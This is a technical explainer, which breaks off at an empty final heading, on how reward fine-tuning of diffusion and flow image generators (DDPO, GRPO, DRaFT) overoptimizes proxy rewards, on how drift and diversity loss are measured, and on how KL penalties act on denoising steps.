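# KL penalties and other defences against reward overoptimization in diffusion fine-tuning

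## How image generators are trained on rewards

Text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion learn from very large collections of captioned pictures to produce similar ones. Users specifically want pictures that look good and contain what the prompt describes. Reward fine-tuning is a second round of training meant to make the generator produce such pictures more often. The pretrained generator makes images, a program scores them, and an update to the generator's weights makes high-scoring images more likely.

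The score is a proxy reward, an imperfect measure of what people want. Optimizing it too far leads to reward overoptimization, or reward hacking, in which the score keeps rising while the images get worse. Most known defences keep the tuned model close to a reference model, usually the frozen pretrained generator. Others change the score itself. Each defence acts on some part of the training loop, which this section describes.

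### From noise to an image

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in many small steps. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the recipe on which later models build. It takes a training image x₀ and mixes it with Gaussian noise ε:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The number ᾱₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step t rises from 1 to T, so x₁ looks like the original and x_T like static. A neural network ε_θ receives xₜ and t and predicts the noise. Training minimises the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t)‖² over random images, steps and noise samples. To generate a picture, the sampler starts from pure noise x_T and repeats one rule, from t = T down to t = 1:

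xₜ₋₁ = (1/√αₜ) · [xₜ − (1 − αₜ)/√(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε_θ(xₜ, t)] + σₜ · z

Here ᾱₜ is the product of all the α values up to t. The bracket subtracts a fraction of the predicted noise, and the last term adds a little random noise z, except at the final step. Each step is a random draw from a Gaussian whose mean comes from the network and whose width σₜ is fixed in advance. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, while reward fine-tuning experiments typically use samplers with about 50.

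Denoising raw pixels takes a lot of computation, so Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, first compress the image with an autoencoder and do all the denoising on the compressed version, called the latent. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 512 × 512 picture becomes a 64 × 64 grid with four numbers per cell. A decoder turns the finished latent back into pixels. The denoising network is a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks its input and then expands it again. The prompt enters through cross-attention layers, which let each region of the latent draw on the encoded words.

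Newer generators use flow matching, which replaces the curved path between image and noise with a straight one. In the rectified-flow version that Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, scaled up, t runs from 0 to 1 and

xₜ = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε

The network predicts the velocity v = ε − x₀, the direction from the image towards the noise, and the sampler follows that direction backwards from t = 1 to t = 0. Noise and velocity carry the same information, since xₜ + (1 − t)v = ε. An important difference for reward training is that the usual flow-matching sampler adds no fresh noise along the way, so the starting noise and the prompt determine the final image.

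Both families rely on classifier-free guidance, a method that Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced to make images follow their prompt or class label more closely. During pretraining the prompt c is dropped at random, so that a single network learns to predict noise with a prompt and without one. At generation time the sampler runs both predictions and exaggerates the difference:

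ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε_θ(xₜ, c) − w · ε_θ(xₜ)

With w = 0, this is the plain prompted prediction. A larger w makes images cleaner but less varied, because samples concentrate where the prompt is most obviously satisfied. A generator that uses guidance has therefore lost some diversity before any reward training starts. In some papers, w denotes what Ho and Salimans call w + 1.

### Denoising as a series of decisions

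A reward model scores a finished picture. It gives no verdict on step 17 of 50, yet the weights that need changing act at every step. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by describing denoising as a Markov decision process, the standard setting of reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves from state to state by choosing actions:

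- The state is the prompt c, the step t and the current noisy image xₜ.
- The action is the next, slightly cleaner image xₜ₋₁.
- The policy, which assigns probabilities to actions, is the Gaussian p_θ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) from the sampling rule above.
- The reward is r(x₀, c) after the last step and zero before it.

The gain from this description is mathematical. Nobody can compute the exact probability that a diffusion model produces a given finished image, because that would mean adding up every noisy path that leads there. The probability of a single step is easy. Up to a constant, its logarithm is −‖xₜ₋₁ − μ_θ‖² / 2σₜ², where μ_θ is the mean that the network supplies. Black and colleagues could then apply the ordinary policy gradient, in a method they call DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization):

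∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ r(x₀, c) · ∇ log p_θ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) ]

J is the expected reward, and E is the average over images that the current model generates. The update raises the probability of every step that led to a high-scoring image, in proportion to the score. It uses only the value of the reward, so any program that returns a number can serve as the reward, including one that measures the size of a JPEG file.

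This formula holds only for images generated with the current weights, so each batch would allow only one update. To make several updates per batch, Black and colleagues multiply each term by the ratio ρₜ = p_θ / p_old, the probability of the step under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated it. They collect 256 images, make four updates, and clip the ratio to a very narrow band around 1, since the estimate becomes unreliable once the two sets of weights differ much. They also normalise the reward separately for each prompt, with a running mean and standard deviation, because some prompts score well whatever the picture looks like and the raw reward would partly measure how easy the prompt was.

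When Black and colleagues trained only the prompted prediction, performance fell quickly after the first round. They suspected that each update left the guidance weight miscalibrated, so they held the weight constant and used the guided prediction in training as well as in sampling.

### Group-relative advantages

Most recent work uses a variant called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which came from language models. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, adapted it to flow matching. For each prompt the model generates a group of G images (24 in their experiments), and each image i gets an advantage, its reward relative to the rest of the group:

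Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

If four images score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, their advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and the update makes the first two less likely and the last two more likely. The group average serves as the estimate of expected reward, which earlier methods often trained a second network to provide. Because the method divides by the group's standard deviation, scores of 0.47, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.53 yield exactly the same four advantages. A small difference that may be only error in the reward model therefore changes the weights as much as a large one.

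The objective, which training maximises, averages the following quantity over all images and steps:

min( ρₜ · Aᵢ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − δ, 1 + δ) · Aᵢ )

The clip removes any incentive to move a step's probability beyond the band of width δ in the direction set by the sign of the advantage. Liu and colleagues also subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the tuned model moves away from the reference model.

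GRPO gives every step in an image's generation the same advantage. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) lists this as a central weakness, because the signal does not distinguish early steps, which settle the layout, from late steps, which refine detail.

Flow matching posed a further problem, because its sampler is deterministic. With the same starting noise it always takes the same path, which leaves no alternatives to compare along the way and no convenient step probability to put into ρₜ. *Flow-GRPO* adds randomness back. For a step of size h, the sampler becomes

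xₜ₋ₕ = xₜ − h · [v + (σₜ²/2t) · (xₜ + (1 − t)v)] + σₜ√h · z

The expression xₜ + (1 − t)v is the predicted noise again. The sampler removes somewhat more noise than usual and replaces it with fresh noise z. In the limit of small steps, the distribution of images at each noise level stays the same, but each step is now a Gaussian draw, as in a diffusion model. To save time, Liu and colleagues generate their training images in 10 steps and keep the usual 40 for actual use. The 10-step images are visibly worse, but the method needs only their relative scores.

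### Reward gradients

Policy gradients treat the reward as a black box, and one number per image is not much to learn from. Many reward models are themselves neural networks, however, and calculus can determine how each pixel would have to change to raise the score. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, use that information. Their method, DRaFT, treats the whole sampler as one long function of the weights and computes

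∇_θ r( sample(θ, c, x_T), c )

The gradient runs backwards from the reward model through the decoder and each denoising step in turn to the network's weights. A run of 50 steps means 50 passes through a large network, and storing all the intermediate values would take too much memory. Clark and colleagues store only the input to each step and recompute the rest when needed.

The gradient also tends to explode over so many steps. DRaFT-K therefore backpropagates through only the last K sampling steps, and K can be as small as 1. This still changes the whole sampling process because every step uses the same weights. Another variant, DRaFT-LV, adds noise to the finished image several times, denoises each copy in one step and sums the gradients, which reduces the variance of the estimate. An earlier method, ReFL, stops the sampler at a random late step, predicts the clean image directly and computes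 the gradient through that prediction.

Reward-gradient training needs far fewer images than policy-gradient training, but it requires a differentiable reward. A count of detected objects has no useful gradient because it changes in whole numbers. Some such rewards have a differentiable substitute. Clark and colleagues, for example, used an object detector's confidence scores in place of a count. Before classifier-free guidance, samplers followed the gradient of an image classifier, and Ho and Salimans pointed out that this resembles an adversarial attack, a search for small changes that fool the classifier. The same concern applies to following a reward model's gradient.

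### LoRA

Either kind of training can update all the weights of the denoising network, as Black and colleagues did in most of their experiments. Many later studies use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised for language models. LoRA freezes each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and adds a learned change beside it:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d × r and A is r × k, with the rank r much smaller than d or k. For a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix and r = 32, the two small matrices hold 65,536 numbers, compared with more than a million in W₀. B starts at zero, so training starts from exactly the pretrained model.

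The constant α is set for training (*Flow-GRPO* uses α = 64 and r = 32, which doubles BA). The LoRA scale α′ is a separate number, between 0 and 1, that multiplies the learned change when the finished model generates images. Setting α′ to 1 applies the full change, and setting it to 0 restores the pretrained model. Because LoRA training never changes W₀, the reference model is always available.

### The rewards and base models that recur

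Several common rewards build on CLIP, a pair of networks that map images and texts to vectors, called embeddings, so that an image and a fitting caption get similar vectors.

| Reward | What it computes | Does it use the prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic score | A human rating from 1 to 10, which a linear model predicts from the image's CLIP embedding | No |
| CLIP score | Similarity between the CLIP embeddings of image and prompt | Yes |
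| ImageReward | A learned human preference that covers match with the prompt, visual fidelity and harmlessness | Yes |
| PickScore | A learned preference from people's choices between images for the same prompt | Yes |
| HPSv2 (Human Preference Score v2) | Also a learned preference from paired choices, in the form of a similarity between image and prompt embeddings | Yes |
| GenEval | Whether an object detector finds the right objects, counts, colours and positions | Only the required objects and their properties |
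| OCR | How closely the text in the image matches the requested text, character by character | Only the words to be written |

The last two follow explicit rules. In *Flow-GRPO*, the counting reward is 1 − |N_gen − N_ref| / N_ref, so an image with three giraffes earns 0.75 if the prompt specified four. The OCR reward is 1 − (character edits needed to correct the text / length of the text), with a minimum of zero. Neither rule measures beauty or realism, and the aesthetic score does not take the prompt into account. Training does not penalize faults that the reward does not measure, so experimenters also track held-out rewards, which are scores not used in the optimization. A score used for training in one paper is often held out in another.

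Four base models come up repeatedly, all with public weights. Black et al. and Clark et al. both used Stable Diffusion 1.4, a latent diffusion model with a U-Net. Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the larger Stable Diffusion XL keep that design. *Flow-GRPO* fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow-matching model that replaces the U-Net with a transformer, which processes patches of the latent and the words of the prompt together.

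## What reward overoptimization does to images and how it is measured

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, give a formal definition of reward hacking, which they take from Cassidy Laidlaw and co-authors. Let J(π, R) be the average reward R of the images that a policy π generates, with R̃ for the proxy reward and R for the true one. The proxy is hackable if

J(π, R) < J(π_ref, R) for some π that maximizes J(π, R̃)

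In words, a generator can have the best possible proxy score and still be worse than the reference model π_ref.

The word "some" makes this a property of the reward more than of any training run. The OCR reward gives the maximum score to any image with the right text, even if the background is grey static. A generator that made only such images would maximize the reward, so the OCR reward is hackable even if training never produces that generator. When people describe an actual run this way, they usually mean, more loosely, that the true reward has peaked and is now falling, even if the images are still better than the reference model's.

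The definition also averages over single images. If R rates each image separately, a generator that makes the same excellent image from every random seed passes the test, though few users would want such a generator.

### Reward errors, drift and diversity loss

Papers often use "reward hacking" for three failures that can occur separately.

A reward error is a high score for an image that fails at what the reward should measure. Black and colleagues, for example, trained a generator on prompts of the form "n animals". LLaVA, a model that describes pictures in words, described each image, and the reward was higher the closer the description came to the prompt. The generator learned to write something resembling the number instead of drawing the right number of animals, and LLaVA took the lettering as the count. One image had "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles.

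Drift can happen even when the reward is correct. When Black and colleagues rewarded large JPEG files, the generator eventually stopped producing recognizable content and made high-frequency noise. Noise does compress badly, so the reward was accurate, but it measured nothing else about the picture. Clark and colleagues overoptimized a similar reward and got images with strong textures, including one of an octopus with more than eight arms.

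The OCR reward causes drift in the same way. He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on this reward without a KL penalty, then prompted the model for a storefront with a word written on it. The images were noisy and unrealistic, with blurred backgrounds. Training on GenEval also produced noise and blur, along with ripples near sharp edges.

Drift is often milder than this, and it need not be a fault. When Black and colleagues fine-tuned with the aesthetic reward, naturalistic animals turned into artistic drawings, which fits the predictor's training data, where the highest-rated images are mostly artwork. Their LLaVA reward for prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike" made the pictures more faithful to the prompts but also more cartoon-like, which the prompts hadn't asked for. They suggest that the pretraining images of such scenes may mostly be cartoons, or that LLaVA may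 recognize simple drawings more easily. A generator has to move away from its pretrained behaviour to learn to put a dolphin on a bike, so a measure of drift alone cannot separate improvement from damage.

Diversity loss is a lack of variety across a set of images, even though each image may look fine on its own. Clark and colleagues found that training on the aesthetic score first improved the pictures and then made them nearly identical. The same thing happens to Stable Diffusion XL after training on PickScore. When prompted for an astronaut on a rainbow unicorn with six different seeds, it generates six high-scoring pictures with almost the same pose and background.

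### Why maximizing a reward favours a single image

That last example comes from Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, who also prove a lemma about it. Among all probability distributions over images for a prompt c, the one with the highest expected reward is

p*(x₀ | c) = δ(x₀ − x*), where x* is the image that maximizes r(x₀, c)

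The symbol δ stands for a distribution with all its probability at one point. The average reward is highest when all the probability is on the best picture, because any picture with a lower reward brings the average down. Suppose three pictures are possible, with rewards of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.20. If they are equally likely, the average reward is 0.66. Dropping the worst picture raises it to 0.895. The objective gives no reason to keep the 0.89 picture either, since dropping it raises the average to 0.90.

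The proof does not depend on where r comes from. Even if r measured perfectly how much people like each picture, the optimum would still be one picture per prompt, so collapse does not show that the reward is wrong.

Clark and colleagues had drawn the opposite conclusion from their near-identical animals, writing that reward hacking "points to deficiencies in existing rewards". Jena and colleagues reply that the cause is the maximization of expected reward itself. Each view fits a different failure. The lemma does not explain the turtles, where a judge whose scores were harder to inflate with lettering would have removed the incentive. In the case of collapse, the reward can still be called deficient because people want variety and it scores pictures one at a time, but more preference data of the same kind would not fix that.

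Two failed remedies that Clark and colleagues tried support this reading. They added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, to the aesthetic predictor, and the images collapsed even at a dropout rate of 95%. Jena and colleagues explain that a reward with dropout, averaged over the random choices, is still a fixed function of a single image, so the lemma applies to it too. Clark and colleagues also tried a bonus for differences between images in the same training batch. The lemma doesn't apply to this reward, because it no longer depends on one image alone. The bonus made the batch more varied but lowered the aesthetic score, and the pictures became overly stylized.

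The lemma requires a unique best image. If several images tie for the top score, any mixture of them is optimal, so Jena and colleagues assume that the reward is not flat at its maximum. That is reasonable for a learned score but not for OCR or GenEval, where many different correct images can all score exactly 1. With those rewards, a perfectly diverse generator could also maximize the reward.

Diversity falls anyway. In *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval with RAM, a fast method that weights the ordinary flow-matching loss by each image's advantage. With a weak KL penalty, diversity had dropped from 0.302 to 0.163 (on a measure explained below) by the time the reward reached 0.95. The lemma cannot explain this drop. A likely reason is that training reinforces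 whichever correct images the generator produces first, and little draws it back towards the others.

The lemma's other condition is unlimited optimization, meaning that training can reach any distribution and continues to the optimum. Real runs are short and often change only LoRA weights, though Jena and colleagues still saw severe collapse with LoRA. The lemma doesn't establish how quickly diversity falls, and in the run by Passaro and colleagues, most of the loss happened within the first 30 training steps.

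### Checking with other rewards

Nobody can compute the true reward R, so experimenters most often use a held-out reward instead. Clark and colleagues trained on HPSv2 and checked with PickScore. Black and colleagues trained on ImageReward with four prompts and checked with the aesthetic score. For one prompt, "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score began to fall within 25,000 reward evaluations.

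A held-out reward is only useful if its errors differ from those of the proxy. HPSv2 and PickScore both start from the same kind of CLIP network, so they may well miss the same flaws. Reward models fail to detect some structural artifacts at all. Held-out rewards can also move in opposite directions. He and colleagues found that after 2,000 steps of GenEval training without a KL penalty, the score on HPSv3, a successor to HPSv2, had fallen from 9.70 to 6.73. The CLIP score had risen slightly, from 28.2 to 28.4, so checking it alone would have missed the damage.

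No reward that scores images one at a time can detect collapse, however accurate it is. For example, given the prompt "a dog" and four random seeds, generator A might make a dog on a beach, on a sofa, in snow and in a park, with scores of 7.3, 7.1, 7.0 and 6.8, while generator B makes the beach picture four times. B gets the higher average reward, 7.3 against 7.05. Adding more reward models does not help if each one still scores each image separately.

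Preference scores can rise during a real run while diversity falls. In the first 30 steps of the GenEval run by Passaro and colleagues, ImageReward, which was not used in training, rose from 0.84 to 1.12 while diversity fell from 0.302 to 0.179. ImageReward later climbed to about 1.2 while diversity stayed near 0.16. The researchers therefore report preference scores but do not use them to measure reward hacking.

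### Measuring drift and diversity

The alternative is to compare whole sets of images. A pretrained vision network turns each image into a list of numbers, called its features, and a formula then compares the features of the two sets.

The Fréchet distance uses the mean μ and the covariance Σ of each set:

FD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₂^½ Σ₁ Σ₂^½)^½ )

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. The best-known version, FID, uses features from the Inception-v3 network and usually compares generated images with real photographs. To measure drift, experimenters instead compare the tuned model's images with the reference model's, so the score excludes faults the pretrained generator already had.

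Passaro and colleagues compute the distance separately for each of 256 prompts, using 64 images per model with the same starting noise across models, and then average the results. If they pooled all the prompts, the large differences between zebras and donuts could hide a loss of variety among the zebras. Their values are far higher than ordinary FID values and can only be compared with each other. They also repeat the measurement with features from a newer network, DINOv2, because earlier research found that Inception features agree poorly with human judgments of modern generators.

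Recall measures how much of the reference model's range the tuned model still covers. Each tuned image has a ball around it in feature space that reaches to its k-th nearest neighbour among the tuned images (Jena and colleagues use k = 10). Recall is the share of reference images that fall inside at least one ball. It is 1 for full coverage and drops towards 0 as the tuned images bunch together.

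Both measures also react when the tuned images are as varied as before but have a different style. Jena and colleagues wanted a number that responds only to the spread, and proposed the spectral distance:

SCD = Σᵢ (λᵢ − λᵢ′)²

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of one set's covariance matrix, in order of size, and the λᵢ′ are those of the other. Each eigenvalue is the variance along one of the main directions in which the set's images differ. Shifting or rotating all of a set's features together doesn't change its eigenvalues.

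A made-up example with a single feature shows the difference. The only eigenvalue is the variance, the square of the standard deviation.

| Model | Mean | Standard deviation | Fréchet distance to reference | Spectral distance to reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuned, images nearly alike | 0 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 14.06 |
| Tuned, new style but equally varied | 3 | 2 | 9 | 0 |

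The collapsed model scores better than the other tuned model on Fréchet distance but much worse on spectral distance. Spectral distance is the better measure for someone who wants a new style, but it is not reliable for detecting blurred backgrounds, because uniformly blurred images can be as spread out as sharp ones.

DreamSim diversity needs no reference model. DreamSim is a network whose distances between images match human judgments of similarity. If z is the image's feature vector, scaled to length 1, then

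diversity = average of (1 − z · z′) over pairs of images for the same prompt

Identical images have a DreamSim distance of 0. LPIPS, an older perceptual distance, mainly reflects colour and texture, while DreamSim also reflects layout, pose and content. He and colleagues also average cosine distances between images, but they use a different network and scale, so their diversity figures (21.84 for the untuned model) cannot be compared with those of Passaro and colleagues (0.302). Neither version measures quality, so a model that generated varied but poor images would score well on both.

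Any of these measures stops being a useful check once training optimizes it. Passaro and colleagues test defences that add a diversity or distance term to the reward. They disregard results from any measure whose vision network is closely related to the one used in training.

### Equal steps or equal reward

Drift and diversity change throughout training, so a comparison of two defences depends on which checkpoints it uses. The easiest choice is to compare checkpoints after the same number of steps. He et al. report two OCR runs after 600 steps that differ only in the KL penalty. Without the penalty, the OCR reward was 0.92 and HPSv3 was 8.32. With it, the OCR reward was 0.86 and HPSv3 was 9.89, slightly above the pretrained model's 9.70. The penalized run has better images but also a smaller gain in OCR reward. The unpenalized run passed through 0.86 earlier, and its images at that point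 may have been just as good.

The ranking of two runs can reverse depending on whether they are compared at equal steps or at equal reward. Suppose an undefended run reaches a reward of 0.86 at step 50, with a drift of 90, and 0.95 at step 100, with a drift of 140. A defended run reaches 0.86 only at step 100, with a drift of 100. The defended run has drifted less at step 100, but the undefended run had drifted less when it reached 0.86, and it got there in half the steps. A comparison at equal steps can therefore make anything that slows training, such as a lower learning rate, look like a defence.

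Passaro and colleagues therefore compare settings at matched reward. They measure the proxy reward on the test prompts every 10 steps and, for each of three training seeds, keep the first checkpoint that reaches a threshold, such as 0.96 on OCR. They include a setting only if all three seeds reach the threshold. They consider two settings tied if their means differ by no more than the larger of their standard deviations across seeds.

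RAM with a KL coefficient of 2 took an average of 67 steps to reach an OCR reward of 0.96, by which point it had drifted to a Fréchet distance of 219. With a coefficient of 5, it took 137 steps to reach the same reward, and the distance was also 137. If the stronger penalty had only slowed training, the two distances would have been about the same, but a comparison at equal steps could not have ruled out that explanation.

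Comparing models at matched reward hides training time, which has to be reported separately. Checkpoints can also be too far apart to match closely. RSM, a rival method, jumped from 0.94 to 0.97 on GenEval between two checkpoints, and Passaro and colleagues had to evaluate it at 0.94. Settings that fall just short of the target reward are excluded. RAM with a coefficient of 6 had the lowest drift of the RAM settings on OCR, at 122, but not every seed reached 0.96. The matched quantity is also still the proxy, so two models with the same OCR reward have equally legible text and may differ in everything else.

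## How a KL penalty works in a diffusion model

With a KL penalty, training no longer maximizes the expected reward alone. For a prompt c, the objective becomes

J(p) = E[ r(x₀, c) ] − β · KL( p ‖ p_ref )

Here p is the tuned model's distribution over finished images, p_ref is the reference model's, and E averages over the tuned model's images. The Kullback–Leibler divergence uses the same average:

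KL( p ‖ p_ref ) = E[ ln p(x₀ | c) − ln p_ref(x₀ | c) ]

The KL divergence is zero if the tuned and reference models have identical distributions. An image that the tuned model makes 100 times as often as the reference model contributes a log ratio of ln 100, about 4.6, to the average each time it appears. The formulas below omit the prompt.

### What the penalized objective aims at

The objective has an exact solution. Define a new distribution p* by reweighting the reference distribution:

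p*(x₀) = p_ref(x₀) · exp( r(x₀)/β ) / Z

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = β ln(p*/p_ref) + β ln Z. Putting this into the objective in place of r leaves

J(p) = β ln Z − β · KL( p ‖ p* )

The first term does not depend on p. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal, so the objective is highest at p = p*, called the tilted distribution. When β is very large, p* stays close to the reference distribution. As β approaches zero, p* concentrates on the best-scoring image, which is the collapse that Jena and colleagues proved for the unpenalized objective.

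*Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Ul Haque and colleagues, 2025) points out that sampling from p* requires no training. One can generate images with the reference model and keep each one with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. The kept images follow p* exactly, so the optimum contains only images that the reference model could already make, but in different proportions.

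A made-up example shows how this affects reward hacking. Suppose 90% of the reference model's images are ordinary, with a proxy reward of 0.5. Another 9.9% are excellent and score 0.8. The remaining 0.1% are exploits, bad images that the reward model scores at 1.0. At β = 0.1 the unnormalized weights are 0.9 · e⁵ ≈ 134, 0.099 · e⁸ ≈ 295 and 0.001 · e¹⁰ ≈ 22, and dividing by their sum gives the second row of the table. The last column assumes that people would score exploits at 0 and give all other images the same score as the proxy.

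| β | Ordinary | Excellent | Exploits | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 30% | 65% | 5% | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 0.05 | 1% | 64% | 35% | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| 0.02 | almost none | 0.4% | 99.6% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

As β falls, the proxy reward rises, but the true reward peaks and then drops below the reference model's. At β = 0.05, the true reward is slightly lower than it was before training, even though the penalty is still active and training has worked perfectly.

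The rarity of exploits in the original model's output gives little protection because the KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of that rarity. If one in a thousand of the original model's samples is an exploit, a generator that makes only exploits has a KL divergence of ln 1000, about 6.9, and the penalty at β = 0.02 is 0.14. If exploits were one in a million, the penalty would only double.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, give a formula for the β at which two outputs become equally likely:

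β = (r₂ − r₁) / ( ln p_ref(1) − ln p_ref(2) )

In the example, excellent images become more common than ordinary ones when β falls below 0.3 / ln(0.9/0.099) ≈ 0.136, and exploits become more common than excellent images when β falls below 0.2 / ln 99 ≈ 0.044. Excellent images are the most common kind only between these two values. Such a range does not always exist; if the exploits scored 1.5 instead of 1.0, no β would make excellent images the most common.

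The optimum depends only on an image's reward and on how often the reference model makes it. The percentages would therefore be the same if the third group contained excellent images that the reference model almost never makes, instead of bad ones, and a β large enough to suppress exploits would suppress those excellent images equally. A KL penalty can reduce reward hacking only to the extent that exploits are rarer than good images under the reference model, and it hinders training whenever the purpose is to teach something the reference model rarely does.

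GRPO's reward normalization also affects the strength of the penalty. Dividing a group's rewards by their standard deviation s, then subtracting β · KL, is roughly like using a coefficient of β · s with the raw rewards. If one group has rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and another has 0.47, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.53, s falls from 0.22 in the first to 0.022 in the second, so the same β has a tenth of the effect in the second group.

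### From finished images to denoising steps

A language model can calculate p(x₀) for any text by multiplying the probabilities of its words. A diffusion model has no such shortcut, only the unmanageable sum over noisy paths described earlier:

p_θ(x₀) = ∫ p(x_T) · ∏ₜ p_θ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ) dx₁ … dx_T

In Stable Diffusion 1.4 each latent holds 16,384 numbers, so with 50 steps this integral runs over 819,200 variables.

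The rejection method above is one way to avoid the integral. Anil and colleagues fine-tune on the accepted images with the ordinary pretraining loss, which applies the penalty to finished images without computing it. In the example with β = 0.05, only about one image in 350 would be accepted, so in practice they keep the best few images of each batch. They prove that this also solves a KL-penalized problem, though with a reshaped reward. If they keep the better image of each pair, the reshaped reward is β ln F(r), where F(r) is the share of reference images scoring below r.

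Most methods use a bound instead. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, a policy-gradient method developed at the same time as DDPO, replace the divergence between images with one between entire denoising paths. Their argument starts from a general fact about KL divergences:

KL(paths) = KL(images) + average KL(paths that end in a given image)

The last term cannot be negative, so the path divergence is at least as large as the image divergence. It is also much easier to calculate. The probability of a path is a product of step probabilities, and the logarithm turns the ratio of two such products into a sum. The factor for the starting noise cancels because both models draw x_T from the same Gaussian. This leaves

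KL( p_θ(x₀) ‖ p_ref(x₀) ) ≤ Σₜ E[ KL( p_θ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ) ‖ p_ref(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ) ) ]

where the noisy images xₜ come from the tuned model's own sampling runs.

Each term compares two Gaussians with the same variance σ² and different means, μ_θ and μ_ref. A sample from the tuned one is x = μ_θ + σz, with z standard Gaussian noise. The difference in log-probability at that point is

( ‖x − μ_ref‖² − ‖x − μ_θ‖² ) / 2σ² = ( ‖μ_θ − μ_ref‖² + 2σ z · (μ_θ − μ_ref) ) / 2σ²

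The noise z averages to zero, so the second term in the bracket does too, and the KL divergence of a step is ‖μ_θ − μ_ref‖² / 2σ².

The means come from the networks' predictions. Both models receive the same xₜ, so it cancels in the subtraction, and in a diffusion model the step penalty becomes

(1 − αₜ)² / ( 2σₜ² αₜ (1 − ᾱₜ) ) · ‖ε_θ(xₜ, t) − ε_ref(xₜ, t)‖²

For the noisy flow-matching sampler of *Flow-GRPO*, with steps of size h, the same subtraction gives

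(h/2) · ( 1/σₜ + σₜ(1 − t)/2t )² · ‖v_θ(xₜ, t) − v_ref(xₜ, t)‖²

In either case, the penalty is the squared difference between the two networks' predictions, multiplied by a known number that depends on the step. Computing it takes one extra pass through the frozen reference model. With LoRA, this pass uses the same model with the learned weight change switched off.

A common simplification omits part of the penalty's gradient. The noisy images xₜ also depend on the weights, because changing an early step alters the images that later steps receive, and the exact gradient has a term for this. Fan and colleagues drop the term to save computation and report that training works well without it. Each step is then penalized for its own deviation, but not for leading the sampler to images where later steps deviate.

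Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, include those later penalties in a soft Q-function, which is the expected final reward minus all penalties still to come, under the best policy. The optimal step is then a tilted distribution, the reference step reweighted by exp(Q/β). However, they approximate Q by predicting the clean image from xₜ₋₁ and scoring it, so the approximation has no separate term for the later penalties either. Zhang, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, avoid the problem by taking the noisy images from a fixed dataset and judging each step by how much it improves the reward if the pretrained model does the remaining steps. The optimum of each step then has a closed form, but the method solves a different problem from the original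 one.

The other simplification is to drop the step-dependent multiplier and penalize E‖v_θ − v_ref‖² alone. Passaro and colleagues call this a velocity anchor. Methods such as RAM compute it on finished images with fresh noise added, rather than on the noisy images from the sampler's path. This makes the penalty's link to the KL divergence between the image distributions even weaker.

These choices explain why values of β from different papers are not comparable. Fan and colleagues give the reward a weight of 10 and the penalty a weight of 0.01, a penalty-to-reward ratio of 0.001, and sum over all steps. The RAM runs described earlier used coefficients from 2 to 6 on an unweighted anchor, with normalized rewards.

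### A penalty on unchanged images

The path divergence includes more than the image divergence, so it can be large even when the images have not changed. This is Passaro and colleagues' main objection to the velocity anchor.

The smallest possible sampler is enough to show the effect. Let the "image" be a single number, produced in one step from starting noise x₁ and fresh noise z, both standard Gaussian:

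x₀ = 0.8 · x₁ + 0.6 · z

Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, the output is also standard Gaussian. Suppose tuning changes 0.8 to −0.8. The output distribution stays the same, so the KL divergence between the two models' images is zero. But for a given x₁ the two models' means are 1.6 · x₁ apart, and the average step penalty is 1.6² / (2 · 0.6²) ≈ 3.6. The tuned model only matches the images to different starting noises, yet this penalty is as large as the KL divergence of a generator that keeps only one in 35 of the reference model's images, since ln 35 ≈ 3.6.

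### The bias from fixed starting noise

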